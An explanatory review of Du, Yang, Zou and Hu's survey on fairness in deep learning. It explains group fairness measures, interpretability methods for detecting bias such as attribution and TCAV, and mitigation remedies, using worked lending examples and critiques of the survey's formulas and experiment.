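# "Fairness in Deep Learning: A Computational Perspective" by Mengnan Du and co-authors

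## What does the survey count as an unfair model?

*Fairness in Deep Learning: A Computational Perspective* (2019), by Mengnan Du, Fan Yang, Na Zou and Xia Hu, surveys how neural networks treat groups of people unequally and the methods for finding and reducing that inequality. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting numbers arranged in layers, and deep learning uses networks with many layers. By 2019, machine learning was used in decisions about credit, jobs, criminal justice and medical care, and researchers had found some of these systems treating people badly. For example, a recruiting tool rated men above women, and face recognition often failed on women with darker skin.

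The survey's four authors, all then at Texas A&M University, posted it as a preprint in August 2019 and revised it in March 2020. *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published it as *Fairness in deep learning* in its July 2021 issue (volume 36, issue 4, pages 25–34). Du now works at The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, according to the author list of *SAEExplainer* (2026), by He, Zhao and colleagues.

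The "computational perspective" in the subtitle covers definitions, tests and remedies that a programmer can write as formulas or code. Du and colleagues say at the start that they leave out work from law and social science. So they take the list of protected attributes (characteristics such as race, gender or age on which decisions should not depend) as given, and do not discuss when an unequal outcome is unlawful or who is responsible for it.

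Between the two preprints, Du and co-authors scaled back their claims for interpretability, the set of methods for showing people what drives a network's output. In 2019 they presented it as part of both detecting and reducing bias, with a table that paired every kind of bias with some form of interpretation at both steps. They acknowledged in the caption that the solutions under review "are not fully based on interpretability". Several of the remedies in that version, such as gathering more balanced data, work without interpreting the network and use interpretation only as a check afterwards. In the revised abstract and that of the published *Fairness in deep learning*, they claim only that interpretability helps to diagnose the causes of discrimination. They also regrouped the remedies in the revision, from two categories, better datasets and altered training, to three stages, adding changes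 to the trained model and its outputs. The revision also includes an experiment of their own.

### Learning from the wrong features

The survey explains bias through how networks learn. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels in the data, without anyone specifying which input features matter. If the labels reflect past prejudice or the labellers' own bias, a network that matches them well will reproduce both. Du and colleagues distinguish task-relevant features from fairness-sensitive ones. Task-relevant features legitimately bear on the prediction, as income does on a loan decision. Fairness-sensitive features, such as a surname or US ZIP code, are tied to a protected attribute. In their account, bias arises when training leads a network to rely on fairness-sensitive features where it should rely on task-relevant ones.

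Removing the protected attribute from the data does not prevent this, and the data often lacks that attribute anyway. Networks usually take raw data such as text, which has no column for race, and the law often forbids companies to collect race or ethnicity. Other features that correlate with the protected attribute can still carry its information and act as proxies. Surnames and ZIP codes can indicate race, and many ordinary words in a text give clues to gender. The survey's term for this overlap is "redundant encodings".

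Du and co-authors also hold that networks amplify the bias in their data as well as copying it. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender used to approve 40% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, two groups of equal size and equal creditworthiness. Suppose 90% of group 0 live in ZIP code A and 10% in B, while 90% of group 1 live in B and 10% in A. The past approval rate is then 43% in A and 67% in B. If a model uses only the ZIP code and outputs the more common past decision for each, it refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B. Group 0's approval rate drops from 40% to 10%, and group 1's rises from 70% to 90%, even though the model never had access to anyone's group.

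This account is weakest in how it separates the two sorts of feature. A first name has no bearing on whether a sentence is sad, so a system that scores the emotion in a text should not respond to names. ZIP codes in lending are harder to classify because they correlate with race but may also carry information about the value of the house that secures the loan. Du and colleagues treat each feature as one sort or the other, and a person has to decide which.

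### Three kinds of unfairness

The survey divides unfair models into three kinds: discrimination via input, discrimination via representation, and prediction quality disparity. In both kinds of discrimination, people get worse outcomes because of their group. Prediction quality disparity means that the model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

The explanation above best fits discrimination via input, because an investigator can trace the unequal outcome to particular features. The survey's leading example is a loan system that disadvantages certain races by marking down people from certain ZIP codes. It also lists the recruiting tool that favoured men, and a system for predicting reoffending in which black inmates were three times as likely as white inmates to be classed as "high risk". That last figure alone shows a difference in outcomes but not which features are behind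 it.

Discrimination via representation can't be traced to a single input feature. A network turns its input *x* into a series of intermediate numbers, its representation, written *h(x)*, which can encode a protected attribute that people can't identify in the input. Du and colleagues cite a network that could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, although eye doctors can find no cue to it in the same picture. They also mention credit-scoring networks that take raw text and end up encoding demographic facts about the writer. The central idea still applies, except that the network relies on a feature it has learned rather than one in the input. The survey lists the retina example as discrimination by gender, but describes only the network's ability to predict sex from the image. A medical prediction might not depend on that information, and the survey gives no figures for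 unequal treatment.

Du and colleagues attribute prediction quality disparity to a different cause, under-representation, which means that the training data contain too few examples of some groups, or poorer ones. The survey's main example is a test of three commercial-style systems that guess a person's gender from a face. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with an error rate of up to 34.7%, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Such gaps can arise even if the systems don't base their guesses on skin colour. The survey also reports that in a widely used subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, women appear in only 41.62% of the images and people over 60 hardly appear at all.

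Scarcity matters because training usually minimises the overall error, which is the average of the groups' errors weighted by their shares of the data. If a group makes up 5% of the examples, cutting its error rate from 30% to 10% lowers the overall error by one percentage point. Cutting the error rate of the other 95% from 3% to 1.9% lowers it by slightly more. If the network cannot do both, minimising the overall error favours the majority.

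So the idea that biased models rely on the wrong features does not account for this third kind of unfairness, and the authors do not claim that it does. The explanation they do give does not fit all their examples equally well. They report that the accuracy of models predicting deaths in intensive care and psychiatric readmissions differs by gender and by type of insurance. A shortage of examples seems an unlikely reason for a gap between men and women in hospital records, so less informative data would have to explain most of that gap.

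### Measuring the gap

One way to judge whether a model is unfair is to measure individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. Du and colleagues set this approach aside because "similar" has no settled definition and because researchers use group measures more widely. Defining "similar" is a real difficulty, but they still face a comparable one in telling fairness-sensitive features from task-relevant ones. Whether two applicants who differ only in ZIP code count as similar depends on whether ZIP code is a legitimate reason to treat them differently, and classifying ZIP code as fairness-sensitive or task-relevant requires the same judgement.

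Group fairness compares statistics across groups. In the survey's notation, *z* is the protected attribute, which is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The true label *y* is 1 for someone who merits the favourable outcome, and *ŷ* is the model's prediction of that label. So p(ŷ=1 | z=0) is the share of group 0 that gets the favourable outcome.

**Demographic parity** requires that share to be the same in both groups:

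p(ŷ=1 | z=0) / p(ŷ=1 | z=1) = 1

In practice, people only require the ratio to reach a threshold, usually 0.8. This test only catches unfairness against group 0, since a ratio of 2 would pass, so group 0 has to be the group suspected of being worse off. Demographic parity does not use the label *y*. The authors consider this an advantage in hiring, credit and criminal justice, where reliable labels may not exist. They also consider it a defect, because the groups may differ in the share of members who merit the outcome, and enforcing equal rates can then harm qualified people outside the protected group.

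**Equality of opportunity** compares only the people who merit the outcome:

p(ŷ=1 | z=0, y=1) / p(ŷ=1 | z=1, y=1) = 1

These are the true positive rates of the two groups. The false positive rates are the same quantities computed for people who do not merit the outcome (*y*=0). **Equalized odds** requires both rates to match across the two groups.

**Predictive quality parity** requires the model to predict equally well for each group. In the survey, quality can mean accuracy, which is the share of all predictions that are right. For yes-or-no decisions, it can also mean precision (the share of approvals that were deserved), recall, or F1, which combines precision and recall. Using recall makes this the same measure as equality of opportunity, because recall is another name for the true positive rate.

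A hypothetical lender with 100 applicants from each group illustrates the measures. In group 0, 40 applicants are qualified, and the model approves 30 of them and 6 unqualified applicants. In group 1, 60 are qualified, and it approves 54 of them and 6 unqualified applicants. The approval rates are 0.36 and 0.60, which gives a parity ratio of 0.60, well below 0.8. The approval rates for qualified applicants are 0.75 in group 0 and 0.90 in group 1. The opportunity gap is −0.15, expressed as a difference because that is easier to read than a ratio. The accuracies are closer, at 0.84 and 0.88, so someone who checked only accuracy might see little wrong.

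A perfect model would approve every qualified applicant and nobody else. The opportunity gap would disappear and both accuracies would rise to 1, but the parity ratio would only reach 40/60, or 0.67, which still fails the 0.8 test. The lender could satisfy demographic parity exactly by giving 50 of the 100 loans to each group, choosing qualified applicants first. It would then lend to 10 unqualified people in group 0 and refuse 10 qualified people in group 1.

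| Measure (group 0, group 1) | Invented model | Perfect model | 50 loans to each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.36, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Parity ratio | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| True positive rate | 0.75, 0.90 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.83 |
| Opportunity gap | −0.15 | 0 | +0.17 |
| False positive rate | 0.10, 0.15 | 0, 0 | 0.17, 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.84, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.90 |

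The even split passes on demographic parity and on equal accuracy, and fails on equality of opportunity. Du and colleagues mention a conflict of this sort, a loan tool that meets demographic parity while violating equality of opportunity, but they do not derive it. The derivation is short. Let *b* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The group's approval rate is then *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*). If equalized odds holds, *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, and the difference between the two approval rates comes to

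(*t* − *f*)(*b*₀ − *b*₁)

This is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and is useless. A better algorithm or a larger dataset can't change this. Equality of opportunity alone is less strict. The lender could approve all 60 qualified people in group 1, and all 40 in group 0 plus 20 who are not qualified. This would meet both that measure and demographic parity, but all 20 bad loans would be in group 0.

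The choice of measure depends largely on how far one trusts *y*. If the figures of 40 and 60 reflect who would really repay, the case for equality of opportunity is strong. If they come from a loan officer's past judgements, they may contain the prejudice under investigation, and a model that matched them perfectly would repeat it. The survey recommends that each field choose the measure, or combination of measures, that suits its own ethical and legal requirements. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to the disciplines the survey left out.

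The formulas also measure fairness for one attribute at a time, so a model can satisfy them for gender and for race while still treating African American women badly. Du and colleagues call this problem intersectional fairness and list it among those that researchers had neglected.

These measures also don't match the survey's central idea, because they compare rates, while the idea concerns what a model relies on. The perfect lender fails the 0.8 test even if it uses only task-relevant features. Another lender could give weight to surnames and still pass, if some other feature happened to offset the effect. Yet when surname and ZIP code are among the features that contribute most to a loan model's prediction, Du and co-authors consider that enough to assert racial discrimination, before anyone has compared approval rates. They are using two standards of unfairness, and to apply the one about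 reliance, an investigator needs some way of finding out which features the model used.

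## How can interpretability show that a model is biased, and how far can it be trusted?

Du and colleagues use two kinds of methods to find out what a network relies on. Local interpretation, which most researchers call feature attribution, scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Global interpretation checks the network's representation for human concepts, such as gender. The survey uses local interpretation to look for discrimination via input, global interpretation to look for discrimination via representation, and both to look for gaps in prediction quality.

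### Tracing a decision to its inputs

An investigator can work top-down, first scoring how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, then picking out the fairness-sensitive features among those with the highest scores. The survey lists four ways to calculate the scores. One is to fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near a particular input and read off the simple model's weights. Another is to alter a feature and measure how much the output changes. A third is to use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input number. The last is to split the prediction into parts that add up to it, such as one part for each word of a text.

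That final step needs knowledge that no attribution method supplies. In the ZIP code example above, the method would assign all the importance to the ZIP code and none to race, so someone has to know that the ZIP code stands in for race. Recognizing such proxies is manageable for a loan form with twenty labelled fields but much harder for a photograph, whose features are pixels.

The bottom-up procedure starts with features that the investigator suspects are tied to a protected attribute. The investigator deletes or replaces them and compares the predictions before and after. One changed prediction could be an isolated case, so the survey calls for a comparison over many similar cases. Replacing a word is usually a better test than deleting it, because cutting out a name may make the sentence ungrammatical, and that alone may change the prediction.

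The survey's example comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition to rate the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. They used 11 templates to produce 8,640 short sentences, many of which differed only in the person mentioned, such as "my daughter" or "my son". To test for racial bias, they compared each system's average score for sentences with 20 common African American first names to its average score for the same sentences with 20 European American ones.

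More than 75% of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender or race. The average gap was under 0.03, but it reached 0.34 for some systems. Of the 46 systems that rated anger, 21 gave higher scores to sentences about women, 13 to sentences about men, and 12 showed no significant difference.

This test only compares outputs, so it needs no explanation method, although Du and co-authors present it as a use of local interpretation. It also works without access to the system's internals. A consistent gap between sentences that differ only in the name must come from the name, so the test gives strong evidence that the system relies on it. Comparing outputs can even catch bias that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, as Karvonen and Marks found with hiring bias in language models. However, a swap tests only the features someone thought to swap. The survey also describes the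 tested systems as deep networks, but support vector machines, an older method, were among the most widely used.

### Looking for a concept inside the network

In a retinal photograph there is no "sex" feature to swap. For such cases the survey recommends concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The method works on a finished network and has five steps:

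1. Collect examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In some experiments Kim and co-authors used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the representation *h(x)* at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from those numbers. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.
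4. For each input of the class under study, such as zebras, calculate how fast the network's score for that class rises as the representation moves along *v*. If *c* is the part of the network that turns the representation into the score, this rate is the directional derivative ∇*c*(*h(x)*) · *v*.
5. Calculate the share of those inputs for which the rate is positive. This share is the TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors").

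Any two sets of pictures will produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. The first version of the survey gives the same figure, but says the check confirms that the network has learned the concept, and leaves the concept's effect on predictions for a second stage. In Kim and colleagues' paper, the check already tests that effect. A linear classifier that sorts new pictures correctly would be a more direct sign that a network encodes gender.

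The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. In a made-up network that represents each picture as two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, the doctor score might be 3*h*₁ − 0.1*h*₂ and the direction for "woman" might be (0, 1). The doctor score then changes at a rate of −0.1 along that direction for every picture, so "woman" gets a TCAV score of 0 and the opposite direction, "not woman", gets 1. These are the most extreme TCAV scores possible, yet moving one unit in either direction changes the doctor score by only 0.1. An investigator can find the size by looking at the rates themselves or by using an alternative given in the survey, which is to add the vector to the representation and see how the prediction changes.

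The survey's example is a network that judges whether the person in a picture is a doctor. According to Du and colleagues, the network had captured gender, and the "not-woman" concept would "dramatically increase" its confidence that someone was a doctor. They give no citation for this classifier and no numbers. Kim and colleagues explain the method, TCAV, with zebras and apply it to general image classifiers and to a model that predicts a diabetic eye disease. The closest match to the doctor example is in a later textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which introduces TCAV with the same unusual word, "doctorness", and the same contrast between woman and not-woman. Both probably draw on a teaching example, perhaps from talks about the method. Without a dataset or a score, the example illustrates how to use TCAV but is not evidence that any real network discriminated.

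### Comparing accuracy between groups

Gaps in prediction quality are the simplest to detect, provided the test data include each person's group and the right answers. Detecting them means splitting the data by group and measuring accuracy in each. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the source of the face-analysis figures above, Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by both skin tone and gender, which revealed the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Averages for all women, or for everyone with darker skin, would have understated it.

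Once a gap in error rates has been found, interpretation can help look for its cause. The survey cites a study of face recognition that used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to a prediction. The network relied on the eye region for lighter-skinned faces and on the nose and chin for darker-skinned ones. Du and colleagues suggest that a network trained on few darker-skinned examples may learn only the strategy that works for the majority. This is plausible, but the maps don't test it. The maps and the error rates come from different studies, and relying on different facial regions may not be the cause of the errors. A better test would be to retrain the network on balanced data and see whether the maps and the gap changed together.

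### From a high score to a verdict of discrimination

Attribution scores cannot settle whether a model discriminates, because a model can stop relying on a protected attribute and still produce most of the same inequality. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, found this with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex, and the attribution to sex fell to zero. But the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap in favourable predictions between the sexes fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Marital status and "relationship", a person's role in the household, were acting as proxies for sex, and the attributions to both had gone up.

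The size of the score for sex therefore does not show whether outcomes are equal. Begley and co-authors also corrected the model to satisfy demographic parity. In the corrected version, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. Sex still contributed to the predictions and helped to close the gap.

Their answer to the problem is to attribute the gap itself. They use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A feature's share is the average change in the total when that feature joins the others, over all the orders in which the features could join. Begley and colleagues apply the rule to a quantity built from the model's output *f(x)* and the protected attribute *z*:

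*f(x)* · (−1)^*z* / p(*z*)

Here p(*z*) is the share of the population in the person's group. In the average over everyone, dividing by p(*z*) cancels the group's size, and the sign makes group 1 count negatively. The average is therefore the mean output for group 0 minus the mean output for group 1. With no features known, the two terms cancel and the starting value is zero. The attributions must then add up to the whole parity gap, expressed as a difference:

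sum of attributions = E[*f(x)* | *z*=0] − E[*f(x)* | *z*=1]

Moving credit from sex to marital status can't reduce this total. But anyone with the group labels can get the same total by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The attributions add a breakdown by feature, and in the experiment that breakdown shifted while the model's behaviour barely changed.

Mougan Navarro (2025) proved a stronger guarantee in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. If people's full lists of Shapley attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the model satisfies demographic parity. Each person's attributions add up to that person's prediction minus the average prediction, so if the lists have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too. The same share of each group then falls above any cutoff.

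Equal outcomes don't guarantee matching attributions. In Mougan Navarro's counterexample, a model adds two features together. In group 1 the first feature lies between −3 and −1 and the second varies around 2, while in group 0 the features are swapped. The totals have the same distribution in both groups even though the attributions differ. Mougan Navarro counts this as unequal treatment, which is debatable, because the model applies the same sum to everyone and only the groups' features differ. The perfect lender of the previous section would also fail a test for matching attributions, because it fails demographic parity. So matching attributions are good evidence of equal outcomes, but a mismatch doesn't prove discrimination.

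People often confuse reliance with outcomes. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. Some articles claim that explanations produce fairness in general, and others that they help people report unfairness, trace its sources or reduce it. Other claims are that explanations inform people's judgements of fairness, make a system seem fairer, or help people put their own idea of fairness into practice. Deck and colleagues found many of the claims vague, or beyond what the methods can do. They conclude that a low score for a sensitive feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness.

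"Fairness in Deep Learning: A Computational Perspective" adds that using a protected attribute can sometimes make a model fairer. If richer students can afford coaching and repeat attempts at an entrance exam, the same mark may mean different things in different groups, and a model that ignores the group will misjudge some applicants. Developers can also deliberately produce explanations that hide bias, so a company's explanation of its own model is weak evidence that the model is fair.

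### Finding a bias that nobody suspected

The name-swap test and the concept vector both need someone to name the suspected feature first. Top-down attribution could in principle reveal a feature that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image networks. They trained the networks to rely on a spurious signal, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In one case they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. Their other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant if adding the signal made it assign more than 85% of other pictures to the associated class, and as normal if the figure was below 10%.

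They then tried feature attribution, TCAV and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. Attribution and TCAV could detect the signal when it was visible and the researchers knew what it was, but both struggled with the blur even then. When the researchers looked only at pictures without the signal, as someone unaware of it would, no method reliably exposed the networks' reliance on it. Attribution also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for networks that did not use it.

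Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a feature attribution method.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
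|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, which indicates caution rather than rejection. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. This is partly reassuring for fairness, because an investigator who checks for race or gender already knows what to look for. The results are more worrying for proxies that nobody has foreseen. However, the results come from images, and an unforeseen proxy may be easier to spot in a table with named columns.

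Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) report a more favourable result in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They used simple pictures of shapes and, for each of three planted signals, trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from one explanation which kind of network it came from, and tested it on new networks. Guessing would be right half the time. On one set of shapes, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time with attribution maps, 80–89% with influential training examples and 71–74% with concepts. On the other set, it was right 99–100% of the time with attribution maps and 57–87% with the other two methods. On this second set, the classifier succeeded with attribution maps even for pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person could see nothing wrong.

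So explanations can contain evidence of an unsuspected signal even when people miss it. However, the classifier learned from thousands of explanations, each labeled by whether the network relied on the signal. Someone auditing a single hiring model has no such collection, and the study offers them no way to see the evidence.

### Can an explanation certify a model as fair?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations of a finished model cannot certify procedural fairness, however good the methods become. They define procedural fairness as giving people who are alike in every task-relevant feature the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. Their argument concerns methods that see only a model's inputs and outputs. A fair and an unfair model could give identical outputs on every input such a method tries,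 and so get the same explanations, but differ on the inputs they receive in use.

The argument is sound for the explanations it covers, although its proof is only a sketch. It does not cover concept vectors, which use the network's representation, so the general claim about all such explanations is too broad. The argument also depends on the tested inputs differing from those in real use, and an investigator can reduce that difference by testing on real cases. It does not contradict Mougan Navarro's guarantee, which concerns outcomes and assumes exact attributions.

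Some of the supporting material in Popoola and Sheppard's survey is less reliable. They say Begley and colleagues showed that explanations are systematically worse for minorities, but that paper divides a parity gap among features and doesn't compare explanations between groups. The argument about certification doesn't depend on this error. However, it is difficult to decide which features are task-relevant, as both their definition and Du and co-authors' account require.

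## Which changes to data, training or outputs reduce bias, and what did the authors' own test find?

Developers can address discrimination via input at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model is trained, and post-processing changes the trained model or its outputs. Du and colleagues describe remedies at each stage and test four of them.

### Changing the training data

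The simplest remedy is to delete fairness-sensitive features such as surname and ZIP code. Du and colleagues warn that this can make predictions worse. It can also leave much of the bias in place. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment on Adult, a set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, the share of high earners was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap grew to 34 points in a simple statistical classifier's predictions, and deleting gender reduced it only to 28.

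A developer can also replace a feature. In the survey's example sentence, "The conversation with Malik was heartbreaking", the word "IDENTITY" replaces "Malik". Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, tested this method on a network trained to detect toxic remarks using 95,692 Wikipedia comments. They replaced every identity term, such as "gay" or "lesbian", with the same marker. On test sentences that differed only in the identity term, the differences in error rates disappeared because the network could no longer tell the terms apart. But accuracy on real comments fell from 95.5% to 93.9%. F1, which is more informative here because fewer than 10% of the training comments were toxic, fell from 0.728 to 0.607.

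Reweighting, a method by Kamiran and Calders, keeps the features and gives some examples more influence in training. Each combination of group *z* and label *y* gets the weight

w(*z*, *y*) = p(*z*) p(*y*) / p(*z*, *y*)

This weight is the share a combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. For example, if 40 of 100 past borrowers in group 0 repaid and 60 of 100 in group 1 did, each person who repaid counts as 1.25 people in group 0 and 0.83 in group 1. Both groups then have a weighted total of 50 repayers.

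Optimized pre-processing modifies the features and labels. It searches for random edits that weaken the link between the label and the protected attribute, while limiting how much any one person's record can change.

### Changing the training

Attribution regularization is the remedy that makes most use of interpretability. A person marks the fairness-sensitive features, and training penalises the network for relying on them. Du and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

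L = d₁(*y*, *ŷ*) + λ₁ d₂(*f*_loc(*x*), *r*) + λ₂ R(θ)

The first term is the prediction error. In the second, *f*_loc(*x*) is the list of attributions for the input, *r* is the person's list of marks, and d₂ is a distance between the two. The third term limits how much the network memorises its training data, and the two λs weight the second and third terms.

For the sentence about Malik, *r* is [0,0,0,1,0,0], with a 1 for the name and a 0 for every other word. Read literally, the second term encourages reliance on the name, because the distance is smallest when the attributions match *r*, with all the importance on "Malik" and none on "heartbreaking". According to the survey's text, the aim is to reduce reliance on the marked features, so the mistake is only in the formula.

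The survey's source for this method has it right. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, multiply each mark by the gradient for that feature, square the result and add up:

Σ_d ( *A*_d · ∂/∂*x*_d Σ_k log *ŷ*_k )²

Here *A*_d is the mark for feature *d* and *ŷ*_k is the predicted probability of class *k*. Features marked 0 add nothing to the penalty, so it depends only on the gradient for "Malik" and is smallest when that gradient is zero. The table compares the two versions on invented attributions. It uses one number per word and squared distance, and assumes zero for the three words not shown.

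| "conversation" | "Malik" | "heartbreaking" | Literal distance | Masked penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network in the middle row ignores the name, yet it has the largest literal distance.

Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients of relevant features instead. They decided against it because those gradients should often be small, and nobody knows in advance how large to make them. In one of their tests, grey patches in the corners of images of handwritten digits revealed the correct digit in training but were random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% when there were no patches. Penalising the gradients at the patches overcame the problem.

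Liu and Avci's penalty does use a distance, but it sets the target for identity terms to 0 and doesn't count other words. Without the penalty, their network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on real comments rose slightly, to 95.8%, and F1 rose to 0.752, so the penalty worked much better than replacing the words, though it increased training time from 1 minute to 30. In a separate experiment with little training data, they set the target to 1 for toxic words to make the network rely on them more, which is what the survey's formula would do with "Malik".

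These results depend on most of the bias coming from the marked words. In 2019 Du and co-authors wrote that attribution regularization also improves demographic parity, but it may barely do so when the data contains proxies. For example, Begley and colleagues trained an income model to ignore sex, and it kept most of its gap between the sexes. Marking marital status and household role as well would remove more of the gap, but it would also remove whatever those features legitimately add to the prediction.

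The prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues avoids the need to mark features by penalising the link between predictions and the protected attribute. Its penalty is their mutual information, summed over both values of each:

Σ p(*ŷ*, *z*) ln [ p(*ŷ*, *z*) / (p(*ŷ*) p(*z*)) ]

This penalty is zero when every group has the same approval rate. It is 0.029 for the invented lender in the first section, which has approval rates of 36% and 60%. It is still 0.020 for the perfect lender, which has rates of 40% and 60%, so the penalty pushes towards demographic parity even when a model makes no mistakes.

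Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn training into a game. One player chooses a classifier and the other sets a price λ for breaking a fairness rule. The first tries to make the following total small, and the second tries to make it large:

error + λ × (unfairness − permitted unfairness)

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.14 and a gap in approval rates of 0.24, when the rule permits a gap of 0.05. If the penalty is 0.1 times the excess gap, the classifier's error plus penalty is 0.159. A fairer classifier with an error rate of 0.18 and a gap of exactly 0.05 has a total of 0.18, so the first player keeps the unfair one. If the second player raises the multiplier to 0.5, the unfair classifier's total rises to 0.235 and the first player switches to the fairer one.

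The game continues until neither player can gain much by changing their choice. The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and the system picks one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that the mixture is close to the most accurate one the rule allows, but this assumes that each round finds the best available classifier, which neural network training does not ensure. The system needs the protected attribute only during training, which is a practical advantage.

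### Changing the outputs

Post-processing adjusts a trained model's decisions, without changing the model, until they meet a chosen fairness measure. A lender might use a different cutoff for each group, or reverse some decisions close to the cutoff. This works even on a model bought from another company. However, it usually requires information about each person's group when the decision is made, which companies often lack. A company that has this information would be treating two applicants with the same score differently because of their race or gender, which many people would call discrimination in itself.

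### The survey's own experiment

Du and colleagues tested reweighting, optimized pre-processing, the prejudice remover and the post-processing method calibrated equalized odds. None of these uses interpretability, so the experiment doesn't measure how much interpretability helps to reduce bias.

They used two datasets. Adult has 48,842 records, with gender as the protected attribute. COMPAS has 6,167 records of criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend, with race as the protected attribute. They started with a three-layer neural network from scikit-learn, a programming library. They ran the experiment three times but did not report how much the runs differed. The table shows the main changes.

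| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, parity ratio | 0.386 (data) | 0.347 (ordinary network) |
| COMPAS, parity ratio | 0.747 (data) | 0.741 (ordinary network) |
| Adult, parity ratio | 0.347 (ordinary network) | 0.961 (prejudice remover) |
| Adult, opportunity gap | −0.094 (ordinary network) | +0.148 (calibrated equalized odds) |

The first two rows bear on the survey's claim that networks amplify the bias in their data. The effect is modest on Adult, and so small on COMPAS that it could easily be chance. Even the Adult result depends on measuring bias as a ratio between groups. Suppose 11% of women and 30% of men in the data are high earners, and a network underpredicts high earnings, at 8% and 23%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls from 0.37 to 0.35, which suggests more bias, but the gap shrinks from 19 points to 15, which suggests less. The simple classifier that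 Kamishima and colleagues describe is much clearer evidence of amplification, but it is not a neural network.

The prejudice remover brought Adult well above the usual threshold of 0.8 but lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. This may not be a result about deep learning, though. Both Kamishima and colleagues' original method and the version in AIF360 (2018), an IBM toolkit that the survey cites, build the penalty into logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. Du and co-authors don't say which form they ran, and scikit-learn's network has no setting for such a penalty, so they probably used logistic regression. In that case, the 1.9 points would include the effect of changing the type of model. Both versions also need the protected attribute at prediction time, a drawback they share with post-processing.

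The survey also argues that a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Its experiment supports this well, since reweighting improved parity but worsened equality of opportunity, much as the even split of loans did in the first section.

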